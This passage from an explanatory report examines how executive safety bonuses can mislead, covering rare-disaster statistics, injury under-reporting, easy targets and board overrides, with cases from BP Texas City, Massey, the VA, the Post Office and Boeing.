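The safer company has a 99.5% chance of a clean year, and the riskier one has a 95.1% chance. After one clean year, the probability that the director's company is the safer one is therefore

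0.995 ÷ (0.995 + 0.951) = 51%

After ten clean years it is still only 61%. Reaching 95% would take about 65 years, longer than almost any director's career.

The director might instead ask how high the disaster rate could be, given a clean record. A common answer is the 95% upper bound, the yearly rate at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 gives a bound of about 3/n, known as the rule of three.

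| Clean years | Probability of being the safer company | 95% upper bound on the disaster rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 3 a year |
| 10 | 61% | 1 every 3.3 years |
| 20 | 71% | 1 every 6.7 years |
| 50 | 90% | 1 every 17 years |
| 600 | over 99.9% | 1 every 200 years |

A company would need about 600 years without a disaster to show from that record alone that its rate was below one disaster in 200 years. It could collect evidence faster by combining its sites, since 30 refineries produce 600 refinery-years of records in 20 years. But that evidence describes the average refinery, and it is useful only if the sites are similar and haven't changed much. At Texas City, capital spending fell by 84% between 1992 and 2000, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, so records from the early 1990s described a better-funded plant.

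A disaster is much stronger evidence about risk than a clean year. If the director's company has a disaster in its first year, the probability that it is the riskier company rises from 50% to about 91%. But a disaster may kill people, and it may come after the company has paid several years of bonuses for clean records.

A bonus for years without a disaster is also a weak incentive. Suppose an executive receives $100,000 for each such year. The expected bonus is about $95,100 a year at the riskier company and $99,500 at the safer one. Making the riskier company as safe as the other would cut its disaster risk by 90% but raise the executive's expected bonus by only $4,400 a year. An executive who does nothing to reduce the risk at the riskier company and leaves after five years has a 78% chance of never seeing a disaster.

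### Measures that are closer to the danger

Boards can learn more from the events and conditions that precede disasters, because these are much more common than disasters. Texas City is a useful test because BP and its consultants had collected several such measures before the explosion. But it is only one refinery, and investigators studied it because it exploded. A measure that gave a warning there might give the same warning at many plants that never have a disaster.

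Leaks and other releases of hazardous material at Texas City rose 52%, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, while managers were celebrating the injury rate. Two counts of that size would typically differ by about 32 through chance alone, so the rise of 208 was almost certainly real, unless staff had become better at recording releases. The change appeared in the release count within two years, but would take decades to see in the number of disasters.

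Companies can also sort releases into tiers by severity, so that a dripping valve doesn't count the same as a cloud of flammable gas. The serious tiers are more relevant to disasters but contain fewer events. If one release in 100 had been serious, the same increase would have taken the serious tier from four events to six, which could easily be chance. A bonus plan that counts only the worst releases therefore has a milder form of the same problem as one that counts disasters. Counting every release equally provides more events to measure, but it rewards managers for fixing the easy ones.

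The cut-off between tiers also matters. BP required its refineries to report oil spills of more than one barrel and any chemical releases reportable to local agencies. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board notes that these limits suited environmental reporting. A smaller leak of explosive vapour could fall below them.

The measure with the best evidence about pay is overdue maintenance and repairs. Until 2003, the refinery's bonus formula included the share of process safety tasks completed. That share fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% by 2004, and the process safety manager said it had fallen since the measure was removed from the formula. This suggests that the bonus had encouraged people to finish the work, or at least to mark it as finished. But this is one manager's account, and breakdowns were taking up more of the maintenance budget at the time, so the change in the bonus may not fully explain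 the drop.

An overall completion rate can also obscure whether the most important tasks are done. At the end of 2004, the refinery had finished only 33% of the actions from its own process safety investigations. A board could give those actions more weight, but the rate would still leave out hazards that nobody had listed. Staff had dismissed the possibility of overfilling the tower, so completing every listed action would not have prevented it.

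Auditors and consultants warned of the danger years before the explosion. An internal study in 2002 reported "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident", and an audit in 2003 found the refinery's infrastructure and equipment in poor condition. Both gave a far more accurate picture of the danger than the injury rate did.

Even so, a board could not easily have used them to single out Texas City. When BP's internal auditors in London reviewed 35 audits from across the company in 2004, they found problems with leadership and accountability in 28 business units (80%). Such a common finding shows that a company needs to improve, but does little to predict which site will have the disaster. To tell sites apart, auditors would have to score how serious the problems were, which takes more judgement than counting them.

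Tying pay to audit findings could also weaken the audits. Managers who lose money over a bad finding have a reason to argue with the auditor or prepare the paperwork just before a visit. Staff at Texas City already had a habit of completing checklists without doing the work, and before the explosion they had marked steps in the startup procedure as complete when they weren't. Auditors who test equipment and watch a startup would be harder to fool than those who only read the forms.

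**Near-miss reports.** A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Near-miss reports can reveal a weak safeguard before all the safeguards fail, but the number of reports is hard to interpret. A rise may mean that the plant is more dangerous or that workers are more willing to report, and a fall may mean that workers have stopped reporting. Of the eight earlier releases from the stack at Texas City, three did not appear in any BP database.

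Paying for more reports doesn't solve this. Texas City employees recorded 48,000 safety observations in 2004 under a programme that focused on workers' behaviour and rarely covered process safety. A board would learn more from how quickly managers investigate serious reports and fix the causes, although someone independent would have to check the fixes.

Automatic records avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on anyone's willingness to file a report. The refinery's computers stored data from the tower's earlier startups, including the many times the liquid went above the instrument's range, but operators hadn't reported these events and managers hadn't reviewed the data. The refinery planned to count how often equipment ran outside its safe limits but hadn't started by the time of the explosion. Such a count still depends on working instruments and sensible limits, and neither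 was assured at Texas City.

Managers find it harder to influence a score from an outside organisation than one they calculate themselves. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reports that performance contracts at the Texas City refinery, which affected managers' pay, used comparisons from Solomon Associates, a firm that measures refineries against their competitors.

In 2004, Solomon's figures gave a warning by ranking Texas City 79th out of 82 American refineries for mechanical availability, the share of time that equipment was ready to run. But they also showed that the refinery spent more on maintenance than similar ones, which made the extra spending look like waste. Managers set a goal of closing the 25% gap, though they could have read it as the cost of repairing a neglected plant.

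Solomon was independent, but it did not rate process safety, so its ratings gave no protection against the most important problem. OSHA concentrated its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that this also left less attention for preventing rare disasters.

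## How reports are suppressed and targets are set to pay out

A safety bonus pays out when a measured result meets a target, so executives can collect it without making anyone safer if the recorded result is wrong or the target is too easy to meet. Staff can leave injuries out of the records, move them into a category that doesn't count, or let a contractor record them instead. Executives can propose goals they would have met anyway, word them too vaguely for anyone to prove a miss, or assess their own performance.

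Injury reports can be suppressed without an executive ordering a cover-up. A company's injury rate depends on many small decisions by workers, supervisors and record-keepers, some of whom have bonuses of their own. At the company with a million working hours described earlier, two workers could save the executive's whole safety payment by getting their cuts stitched privately and not reporting them.

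### Injuries that nobody reports

*Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, examined safety bonuses and prizes for workers. It distinguished rate-based programmes, which reward low numbers of reported injuries, from behaviour-based programmes, which reward actions such as pointing out a hazard. GAO surveyed manufacturing sites with at least 11 workers and estimated that 22% had a rate-based programme in 2010 and 14% had a behaviour-based one. Some had both, so 25% had at least one.

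Nearly three-quarters of the manufacturers with rate-based programmes rewarded workers for having no reported injuries. Under such a plan, a worker or a whole team can lose the reward because of a single report.

Customers may add to the pressure, because some ask for a manufacturer's injury rate before they sign a contract. Among contract manufacturers whose customers had asked, 38% had rate-based programmes, compared with 13% of those whose customers hadn't. Both estimates have wide margins of error. Company size may explain part of the gap, since 45% of manufacturers with at least 250 workers had such programmes, compared with 12.5% of those with fewer than 50.

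GAO also interviewed more than 50 researchers, officials, and union and employer representatives. Several said that rewards for low injury rates may discourage workers from reporting injuries, especially when the injury is minor or easy to hide and the reward is large. Team rewards make this worse, because colleagues lose money when one person reports an injury.

Little research had tested these opinions. GAO found 26 sound studies of workplace safety, of which six evaluated incentive programmes. Two of those six examined the effect on reporting, and neither found one. But only one of the two covered rate-based rewards, and it relied on what nurses in two states believed about reporting in their workplaces, which is a weak way to detect hidden injuries. Another of the six found that rate-based programmes had no effect on the injury rate. That is some evidence against widespread hiding, because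 hiding should have lowered the rate.

Researchers rarely see workers' medical records, so they can't easily count injuries missing from employers' logs. A study of a large retail chain partly avoided this problem by examining drug tests given after accidents. It found evidence that the tests discouraged workers from reporting minor injuries that were easy to hide. Taking a drug test is different from losing a bonus, but the finding suggests that workers consider the personal consequences of reporting an injury.

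Coal miners have described how safety bonuses suppress injury reports. Between 2009 and 2012, the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health assessed five underground mines, and its researchers Peters and Kosmoski wrote up the findings for the mining industry. Four of the mines offered every miner money or goods if nobody reported an injury for a set period, such as a month. One miner said that a shift had recorded no injuries for more than 500 days, although people had broken a leg and a foot in that time. Another knew someone who didn't want to report an injury because the rest of the shift would be angry about losing the bonus.

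All five mines also paid bonuses for the amount of coal they produced. One offered two more, equal in size, for moving its longwall, the huge machinery that cuts coal from a long face. Miners earned the first by finishing within a set number of days and the second by finishing without an injury that kept anyone off work. They therefore had reason to hurry to earn the first and to hide injuries to earn the second. One miner said that anyone who reported an injury during the move might as well leave the mine.

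Only 45.7% of the 1,356 miners who answered a questionnaire agreed that management did not tolerate retaliation against people who raised concerns. Peters and Kosmoski did not count unreported injuries, and their five mines can't represent the whole industry. They also noted that group rewards can lead miners to watch out for each other and fix hazards. Earlier research they cite suggests that government databases miss about 60% of injuries. Bonuses may be one cause, but workers also stay silent because they fear reprisals or think an injury is too small to mention.

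### Injuries that count for less

The miner who described workers with broken bones said they had one day to see a doctor and then came back, and that anyone who couldn't do their usual job spent the day in the office.

Many companies track a lost-time injury rate, which counts only injuries that keep someone away from work. If a miner with a broken leg spends the shift in an office chair, the injury can stay out of that rate. Light duty is often reasonable, since many injured people can do some work and would rather not stay at home. But a manager whose bonus depends on the rate may bring people back to keep it low.

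The recordable injury rate is harder to lower this way because it also counts injuries that lead to restricted duties or medical treatment beyond first aid. But a company doctor can still change the rate by choosing how to close a cut, because US rules count stitches as medical treatment and adhesive strips as first aid.

A company can also lower its reported injury rate by hiring contractors for dangerous work. Suppose a site has 1,000 employees who work 2 million hours a year and have 20 recordable injuries, a rate of 2.0 per 200,000 hours. The 200 employees in the most dangerous jobs work 400,000 of those hours and have 10 of the injuries. If the company gives those jobs to a contractor and counts only its own staff, it reports 10 injuries in 1.6 million hours, a rate of 1.25. That is more than a third lower, even if the same people still do the same work.

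Companies outsource for many other reasons, and some include contractors in their safety figures. A reader of a proxy statement needs to know whether the figure used to set the bonus includes them. Transocean's figure left out the two Deepwater Horizon victims who worked for other companies.

*Fatality and Injury Summary*, a federal table for the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, also lists the operator's and contractors' injuries separately. In 2000 the operator had 12 non-fatal injuries that cost working days and its contractors had 11, but the operator's injury rate included only its own 12. Contractors had at most one such injury a year from 2002 to 2009, so the table gives no sign that the operator later moved injuries to them. The mine had other problems with its reporting.

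### Massey Energy and Upper Big Branch

On 5 April 2010, a coal dust explosion killed 29 miners and injured two at Upper Big Branch, a mine run by a subsidiary of Massey Energy. The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) called it the largest American coal mine disaster in 40 years.

The pay criteria for Massey's chief executive included a safety measure, and the company said 2009 was its best year ever on that measure, according to an NPR report carried by LAist. Massey also said its lost-time rate had been better than the industry average in 17 of the previous 19 years. The pay criteria left out the safety violations that had led federal inspectors to watch the company closely.

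After the explosion, federal officials audited the mine's accident reporting. The audit ran from June to September 2010, according to MSHA, and the officials cited the company for more than 20 events it had failed to report. Four of the citations concerned the explosion. Schmidt reports in *Some Massey accidents not reported* that the others covered events from January 2008 to early 2010, including roof falls, injuries to workers, and two miners who had asked to leave dusty areas after developing black lung disease.

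At a mine this size, a few missing injuries could change the rate noticeably. The operator reported 14 lost-time injuries over 482,132 hours in 2009, a rate of 5.81, and three more would have raised it to 7.05. A roof fall that injures nobody doesn't affect the rate, but if the operator doesn't report it, inspectors lose a warning.

The audit shows that the mine under-reported accidents, but not that the chief executive's bonus was the reason. Accident reports can bring inspectors and interrupt production, which is another possible motive, and in 2011 the Department of Labor concluded that the company had promoted a culture that "valued production over safety". A few injuries at one mine would also have made little difference to a company-wide figure.

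The mine's official rate looked bad even without the missing reports. It rose from 2.41 in 2007 to 6.07 in 2008 and was 5.81 in 2009, the year Massey described as its best. Some of that rise may be chance, because the 2007 rate reflects only five injuries. Still, the chief executive's bonus was based on the company's average, so it gave him little reason to worry about one mine.

### What US law allows

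OSHA, which covers employers in most American industries, amended its record-keeping rule in 2016 to protect workers who report injuries. As of August 2026, the rule bars employers from punishing anyone for reporting an injury and from using a reporting procedure that would discourage a reasonable employee from reporting one accurately (*Employee involvement*, in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations).

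The text doesn't mention bonuses, so whether they are legal depends on how OSHA interprets it. Eight industry groups sued in 2016, claiming that the new provisions unlawfully banned or limited safety incentives and post-accident drug tests. A federal court in Texas refused to block the provisions, as Safety+Health's *Dec. 1 enforcement deadline for recordkeeping anti-retaliation provisions remains on track* reported.

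OSHA then became more permissive. In *Clarification of OSHA's Position on Workplace Safety Incentive Programs*, Stille (2018) told the agency's regional offices that employers may use rate-based programmes that don't discourage reporting. An employer may even withhold a bonus because of a reported injury, as long as it has taken adequate precautions to make workers feel free to report. When the reward is substantial, a written promise not to retaliate may not be enough. Stille suggests that employers also reward workers for spotting unsafe conditions, train them in their reporting rights, or check how willing they are to report.

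The trade magazine ISHN criticised the memo as a return to blaming the worker. The memo is looser than the standard OSHA set in 2011 for its Voluntary Protection Programs, which exempt employers with exemplary safety systems from routine inspections. That standard barred participants from rewarding low injury rates. According to GAO, one regional office estimated that almost 20% of its participants had reward programmes that broke the new policy.

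The rule mostly doesn't cover executive bonuses. Stille says employers may judge managers by their unit's lack of injuries. A chief executive who loses part of a bonus after a worker gets hurt has not been penalised for reporting anything. The rule becomes relevant when executives pass the pressure down, for example through a site manager who threatens workers or withholds their prizes.

OSHA does not appear to be planning to amend this provision, since a summary of its July 2026 agenda by the law firm Orr & Reno (2026) lists no such proposal. Court challenges may be a bigger threat. That same month, a federal appeals court struck down OSHA's requirement to record work-related mental illnesses, ruling that Congress had authorised records only of physical conditions (National Law Review, *Fifth Circuit Vacates OSHA Rule Requiring Employers to Record Work-Related Mental Illnesses*, 2026). National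 Law Review's *5th Circuit May Have Opened Door to New Challenges* (2026) argues that employers could use similar reasoning against the deadlines for reporting deaths and serious injuries. The court did not rule on the protection for workers who report.

### Hidden waiting lists at veterans' hospitals

In a well-documented case, staff at hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs falsified patients' waiting times. The department wanted new patients to get an appointment within 14 days. Managers' awards and salary increases depended partly on performance appraisals that took waiting times into account.

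In May 2014, the department's inspector general published an interim report on its hospital system in Phoenix, Arizona. Investigators found about 1,700 veterans who were waiting for a primary care appointment but were not on the official electronic waiting list. They also checked the records of 226 patients. According to the hospital's data, these patients waited an average of 24 days for a first primary care appointment, and 43% waited more than 14 days. The investigators found that the average wait was actually 115 days and that about 84% waited more than 14 days.

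Some staff kept patients' details on paper printouts instead of entering them on the electronic list. Others changed the date from which the wait was measured. A scheduler would find the next free appointment, perhaps three months away, and record it as the date the patient wanted, so the computer calculated a wait of zero days.

A more demanding target would not have solved this. A department-wide audit in June 2014 concluded that hospitals could not meet the 14-day goal with the appointments they had, and the department removed the goal from performance plans. When staff can't reach a target honestly and can easily edit the data, a tougher target gives them more reason to cheat. A goal of zero injuries at a large construction company could have the same effect.

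### Goals that are easy to reach

People can be fired for falsifying records, but an executive can legally negotiate an easy target. The compensation committee makes the final decision, but it relies on management for much of its information about the business. Suppose a company's recordable injury rate has stayed close to 1.0 for three years, and the committee sets a target of 1.2. The executives would earn the full safety payment unless the rate rose by more than about 20%.

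The clearest statistical evidence about bonus goals comes from financial measures. *Compensation goals and firm performance* (Bennett, Bettis and colleagues, 2017) compared companies' results with the goals in their executives' pay contracts. Far more companies narrowly beat a goal than narrowly missed it, whereas the numbers should be about equal if results fell around the goal naturally. The imbalance was especially strong for earnings goals and where pay depended on a single goal.

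The companies' accounts suggest that this clustering comes from executives raising this year's profit without improving the business, rather than from working harder when a goal is within reach. Companies that just beat their goals for earnings per share spent less on research and development. They also had unusually large accruals, which are accounting entries that change reported profit without any cash changing hands.

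Clustering could also occur with injury goals, which the study did not cover. A company close to its injury target can review borderline cases in December and decide that one needed only first aid.

Badawi and Bartlett (2024), in *ESG Overperformance?*, used proxy statements from 2023 to examine how often S&P 500 companies miss their goals. Only 2% of companies with ESG goals, a category that includes safety, reported missing all of them, whereas 22% missed all of their financial goals.

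Part of that gap may come from the way the study counts a miss. If companies missed each goal 30% of the time, and the misses were independent, a company with one goal would miss all its goals 30% of the time, a company with two 9%, and a company with four less than 1%. Companies with many ESG goals would therefore rarely miss them all, even if every goal were demanding. Companies also tend to miss their financial goals together, because a recession hurts sales, profit and cash flow at once. Comparing individual goals would be more informative. Even so, the gap is large enough that many ESG goals are probably easier than the financial goals beside them.

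### Vague goals and scores that executives give themselves

A shareholder needs to know a safety goal's weight, threshold, target and result to judge whether it was demanding. *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2022) covers the disclosure of this kind of information by companies in the S&P 100 index. About half of them used ESG measures in their chief executive's pay. In almost all of those cases, outsiders could not tell from the disclosures whether the measures gave the executive a real incentive or simply added to the pay.

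A company may have good reasons to keep a target confidential, or may use a broad goal because no number measures what it wants. A board that wants better maintenance, for example, might sensibly ask an engineer to judge it instead of counting repairs. But no result would count as failing a goal like "strengthen our safety culture", so the score depends entirely on who assigns it.

The British Post Office paid a bonus based on a judgement that nobody had made. The state-owned company had wrongly prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches, using evidence from a faulty computer system called Horizon. A public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams was examining what had happened, and the executives' bonus plan included a measure of the company's cooperation with the inquiry.

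The Post Office recorded this measure as achieved in its 2021/22 annual report. The report described the measure as including confirmation from Williams and his team that the company's performance had helped the inquiry finish in line with expectations. Williams had given no such confirmation, and the inquiry was still hearing evidence. After the false claim came to light in 2023, the company apologised, and its chief executive, Nick Read, returned his payment for that measure.

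The measure was well designed in that it relied on an independent assessor with no reason to flatter the company. It failed because the company could record the assessor's approval without asking for it. A committee can prevent this by getting confirmation directly from the assessor before approving the payment.

### Telling gaming from real improvement

High safety scores may also mean that safety has improved, which is the purpose of the bonus. A company that hits its injury target every year may simply be good at preventing injuries. A board that chooses goals for work already under way and likely to succeed may not intend to inflate pay.

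Gelman (2026), in *Fewer Injuries, Fewer Counters*, reports that the official count of injuries at private employers in the United States fell by 15.5% between 2016 and 2025, or nearly 2% a year, to the lowest level since the series began in 2003. If hours worked stayed the same, a company that only matched this trend would beat a target set at the previous year's result in most years.

Gelman, a workers' compensation lawyer, doubts that the official figures still capture what happens in workplaces. Recorded injuries and illnesses fell by 3% in 2025, but about half of that drop was in illnesses, mainly respiratory cases, rather than accidents. The overall rate per 100 full-time workers stayed at 2.3. Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026) reports that the Labor Department's inspector general has found injury data missing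 for some employers.

For a single company, a board could compare the injury rate with records that are harder to change.

| Evidence | If fewer people are getting hurt | If people are hiding or moving injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic records and insurance claims | Fall with the injury rate | Stay level while the rate falls |
| Injuries too severe to hide | Fall along with minor ones | Stay level while minor ones fall |
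| Contractors' injuries | Stay level or fall | Rise as employees' injuries fall |
| Timing of reports | No link to the bonus | Drop when one more case would cost the bonus |

A board can't answer the question from any single row. Workers who hide an injury from their employer may not file an insurance claim for it either. A company might also have prevented many cuts and falls without doing anything about severe accidents, and its figures would look the same as if minor injuries were being hidden. At most companies, severe injuries are so rare that a board would need several years of figures.

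The most direct way to check an injury log is to compare it with medical records and ask workers what happened. OSHA began such an audit in 2009. GAO reported that almost half of the 264 worksites OSHA had inspected by October 2011 had errors that affected the rate it uses to choose sites for inspection. Most of the errors were fairly minor, such as a wrong number of days off work, and OSHA had not chosen the sites to represent the country. A company could get better evidence by having outsiders audit randomly chosen sites and comparing those where managers' pay depends on injuries with those where it doesn't.

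Easy targets are simpler to detect than suppressed reports, because the company already has the data. If it published each year's threshold, target and result for the past five years, shareholders could see whether it ever set a target worse than the previous year's result, and how often executives missed the target. With the same data from many companies, researchers could repeat the test that Bennett and colleagues ran on financial goals, by counting how many injury rates only just meet the target.

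## How boards change the result after a shock

A compensation committee can override its bonus formula and pay executives more or less than the formula gives. Transocean's committee, for example, cut part of the executives' safety payout after the Deepwater Horizon explosion. Boards are most tempted to override the formula after a shock, such as a fatal accident, a pandemic or a collapse in the share price, because the goals they set beforehand may no longer fit the year. Some of the ways boards help executives after a shock never appear in the bonus figure.

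### What each kind of override is worth

The executive in the earlier examples has a target bonus of $1.5 million and a scorecard weighted 80% on financial results, 10% on strategic goals and 10% on safety. Suppose the financial score depends only on profit. A profit of $900 million scores 50%, $1 billion scores 100% and $1.1 billion scores the maximum of 200%. The score rises linearly between these points and is zero below $900 million.

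An explosion then costs the company $300 million, reducing its profit from $1.02 billion to $720 million. It meets its strategic goals but scores zero on safety, so the formula pays 10% of the target bonus. The table compares this payout with what the committee could do instead. The 75% judgement and the size of the retention award are illustrative.

| Decision | How the committee reaches it | Executive receives |
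|---|---|---|
| Follow the formula | Profit of $720 million scores 0% | $150,000 |
| Exclude the cost of the disaster | Profit of $1.02 billion scores 120% | $1,590,000 |
| Lower the goal in mid-year | $720 million becomes the target and scores 100% | $1,350,000 |
| Use judgement instead | The committee decides the year deserves 75% | $1,125,000 |
| Grant a retention award | $1.5 million of shares for staying two years, on top of the formula bonus | $1,650,000 |
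| Exclude the cost, then halve the bonus | Half of $1,590,000 | $795,000 |
| Cancel the bonus | The committee pays nothing | $0 |

If the committee excludes the cost and then halves the bonus, the company can truthfully announce that it cut the executive's bonus by 50% because of the explosion. The executive still receives more than five times the $150,000 that the formula gives with the cost included. If the committee leaves the cost in and cancels the bonus, the executive loses only that $150,000, because the fall in profit has already removed the rest. A cut matters most when the harm barely affected the financial score, for example because there were few victims or the lawsuits will take years.

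Boards can also reprice options. Suppose an executive holds options to buy 100,000 shares at $100 and the share price falls to $60, so that exercising them would lose money. If the board lowers the exercise price to $60 and the shares recover to $80, the executive gains $2 million, while a shareholder who bought at $100 is still down 20%.

A new employer can also undo a penalty. When Boeing hired Jesus Malave as finance chief in 2025, it gave him $7 million in cash to offset shares that his previous employer had clawed back, according to Boeing's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026).

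### When relief is fair

The main argument for relief is that executives shouldn't gain or lose from luck. Holmström gave it a precise form in *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), in what economists call the informativeness principle. Suppose pay already depends on a result x, such as profit, and the board could also take account of some other information y. Adding y can improve the contract unless the probability of seeing x and y together, given the executive's action a, splits into two parts:

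f(x, y | a) = g(x, y) × h(x | a)

The action appears only in the part that depends on x. If the equation holds, anyone who knows x learns nothing more about the executive's action from y, so the board should ignore y. Otherwise y is useful, and competitors' profits are a common example. If a company's profit falls by 30% while its competitors' profits fall by 25%, most of the fall probably has nothing to do with its own executives.

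This supports relief for an airline's executives in a pandemic, but it doesn't support ignoring the cost of an explosion at the company's own plant. As the earlier comparison of a safer and a riskier company showed, a single disaster is strong evidence of how well executives controlled the risk. Its exact cost is weaker evidence, because the same leak might kill nobody or 15 people depending on who is nearby. A committee could reasonably limit how much an unusually large bill reduces executives' pay, while still cutting their pay for the accident itself.

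Boards also argue that no formula can cover every event. Once a shock has made every goal unattainable, the bonus gives executives no reason to do better for the rest of the year. A formula can also pay too much, as Transocean's would have.

The objection is that executives will expect relief and take more risk. If a decision raises the chance of a disaster by p, a disaster would cost the executive L in lost bonus, and the board restores the bonus with probability q, then

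Expected penalty = p × (1 − q) × L

In the example, excluding the cost restores $1.44 million. If postponing repairs raises the chance of the explosion by 1 percentage point, an executive who expects no relief faces an expected loss of $14,400. An 80% chance of relief reduces that to $2,880. If the savings on repairs add $10,000 to the bonus, the executive gains on average from postponing them only in the second case.

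The problem is worse if boards raise payouts after bad luck but don't reduce them after good luck. A gamble with equal chances of a 200% and a 0% payout pays 100% on average, the same as a steady year. If the board raises the 0% payout to 80%, the average rises to 140%.

*Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2001) tested whether companies pay their chief executives for luck. One test used oil companies, whose profits rise and fall with a world oil price that no single chief executive controls. Pay rose when the oil price lifted profits, and across the paper's tests, pay responded about as strongly to luck as to performance in general. Companies with a large shareholder on the board paid less for luck, which suggests that close supervision limits such pay.

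Whether boards are more forgiving of bad luck is less certain. Garvey and Milbourn (2006), in *Asymmetric benchmarking in compensation*, estimated that executives lose 25% to 45% less from bad luck than they gain from good luck. Daniel, Li and Naveen disputed this in *No Asymmetry in Pay for Luck* (2020).

Bebchuk and Fried attribute such patterns to managers' power over their boards. In *Pay Without Performance* (2004), they argue that directors have little reason to bargain hard with a chief executive they have to work with and who can influence their reappointment. The main limit on pay is outrage among shareholders and the press, so boards prefer kinds of pay that outsiders find hard to see or criticise. On this view, boards are more likely to grant a retention award or set an easier goal next year than to rewrite a bonus openly.

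A more innocent explanation for rewarding executives for luck is that they get better offers elsewhere when their industry is doing well, so companies pay more to keep them. That doesn't explain generous pay after an accident that has made an executive less attractive to other employers.

### The pandemic as a test

COVID-19 gave thousands of boards a reason to protect executives' pay at the same time, and few people could blame executives for the pandemic. *Pandemic Pay Plunderers* (2021), a report by the Institute for Policy Studies, which is critical of high executive pay, examined the 100 companies in the S&P 500 with the lowest median worker pay. It found that 51 had changed their pay rules in ways that helped the chief executive. Boards lowered goals, left the worst months out of the calculation, granted retention awards or replaced performance awards with shares that only required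 the executive to stay.

Chief executives' pay at those 51 companies rose by an average of 29% in 2020, while median worker pay fell by 2%. The companies are low-wage employers, a group that includes many of the restaurants, hotels and shops the pandemic hit hardest, so these figures don't represent large companies in general. They also don't show how much of the increase came from the rule changes.

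In its 2020 guidance, Institutional Shareholder Services, the largest proxy adviser, was willing to accept lower goals for annual bonuses or the use of judgement if the company explained its reasons and the payout still looked reasonable. But it generally opposed changes to long-term awards already under way, which should cover bad years as well as good ones. In Britain, the Investment Association, which represents fund managers, told companies not to adjust existing performance conditions for the pandemic. It also expected companies that had taken government support not to pay bonuses, except in unusual circumstances.

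Most companies still won their advisory votes on pay in 2021, but shareholders rejected some conspicuous changes. In August 2020, General Electric had replaced its chief executive's share award with one that had lower share-price hurdles, and about 58% of votes went against the company's pay. At Norwegian Cruise Line, the chief executive's reported pay doubled in 2020 although the ships were idle for most of the year, and over 80% of votes went against the company's pay.

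### Boeing's 737 MAX costs

Boeing has had to decide several times how much safety failures should affect pay. Two crashes of its 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Regulators then grounded the aircraft, and Boeing couldn't deliver new ones.

Boeing's 2019 bonus formula had no safety measure. Half of it depended on free cash flow (the cash left after operating costs and investment), a quarter on revenue and a quarter on earnings per share. The company's *2020 Proxy Statement* (2020) reports free cash flow of minus $4.3 billion against a target of $15.0 billion. Revenue was $76.6 billion against a target of $111.0 billion, and earnings per share were negative, so the formula paid nothing.

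The compensation committee could adjust results for significant events outside management's control, such as regulatory changes. A generous committee might have argued that the grounding qualified, but this one adjusted neither the 2019 bonus nor the three-year performance awards ending that year, and both paid nothing.

But leaving the formulas alone also helped the executives. A separate share award compared Boeing's shareholder return with that of other companies over three years. Boeing still ranked third out of 22, because the period began in early 2017, before a long rise in its share price. The award paid 175% of target. With the programme's usual mix of awards, an executive who stayed would have received

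0.50 × 0% + 0.25 × 175% + 0.25 × 100% = 69%

of the target long-term award, before any change in the value of the shares. The final 25% was in restricted stock units that needed only continued service.

The committee also rated each executive individually, and from 2019 it took advice on these ratings from the board's safety committee. Ratings could range from 0% to 200%, but those for 2019 all fell between 95% and 107% and averaged 102%. The ratings had no effect on that year's bonus because the company score was zero, but they helped set the size of executives' share awards in 2020. The average excludes the two people with the most direct responsibility, chief executive Dennis Muilenburg and the head of the commercial aircraft business, Kevin McAllister, who left in 2019 and got no rating.

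Muilenburg received no severance pay but kept part of his earlier long-term awards. McAllister forfeited his unvested shares and received $14.75 million, roughly the value of a pension he had given up at a former employer.

For 2020, the committee set new goals that allowed for Boeing's troubles. Boeing's 2021 proxy statement says that the company used ranges for the company-wide and commercial aircraft targets because nobody knew when MAX deliveries would resume. The company-wide cash flow target was minus $19.4 billion, so executives came close to it even though Boeing used up $19.9 billion that year.

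Including the expected cost of a disaster in a bonus target isn't necessarily a favour to executives, because a realistic target has to reflect the year ahead. But once that cost is included, it stops reducing the bonus, and no one has to approve an override. Boeing's payout scores for 2020 ranged from 49% to 86% across its three businesses.

The committee again left the old three-year awards unchanged, and those for 2018 to 2020 paid nothing. For 2021 it stopped granting performance awards, saying that the pandemic made achievable long-term goals too hard to set. Executives instead received half their long-term pay in restricted stock units and half in options with an exercise price 20% above the market price. Unlike the options, which required the share price to rise, the stock units would pay something even if the company did badly.

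Boeing also added goals for employee safety, product safety and quality to the 2021 bonus. Each could add 5 percentage points to the financial score, but only if the company-wide financial score reached 50%. This was the reverse of a safety gate, since a bad financial year could cancel the reward for safety.

### The chief executive's $7 million award

David Calhoun, a Boeing director since 2009, became chief executive in January 2020. His pay included a share award worth about $7 million that depended on seven goals. One was returning the 737 MAX safely to service with regulators' approval. Others included bringing the new 777X airliner into service, flying a crew on the Starliner spacecraft, reorganising the company's engineers and completing joint ventures with the Brazilian manufacturer Embraer. He would lose the whole award unless the committee certified by the end of 2023 that he had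 substantially achieved the goals.

Requiring Calhoun to meet all seven goals made the award hard to earn. If each goal had an independent 90% chance of success, the chance of meeting all seven would be 48%. The requirement also weakened the incentive for safety, because he would earn nothing from this award for the safe return of the MAX if he missed any other goal. The 777X goal gave him a personal reason to want a new aircraft in service by a fixed date.

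Boeing ended the Embraer deal in April 2020, and the MAX returned to service late that year. In 2022, Boeing announced that the 777X would not reach airlines until 2025, and that August the board decided that the award would not vest. Boeing's *2023 Proxy Statement* (2023) says that Calhoun had achieved or was on track to achieve most of the goals, but could not achieve all of them. FOX 13 Seattle's *Boeing CEO loses $7M bonus, keeps $22.5 million compensation* (2023) reported that the board described the 777X delay as "largely beyond Mr. Calhoun's control", although some of his decisions had contributed to it.

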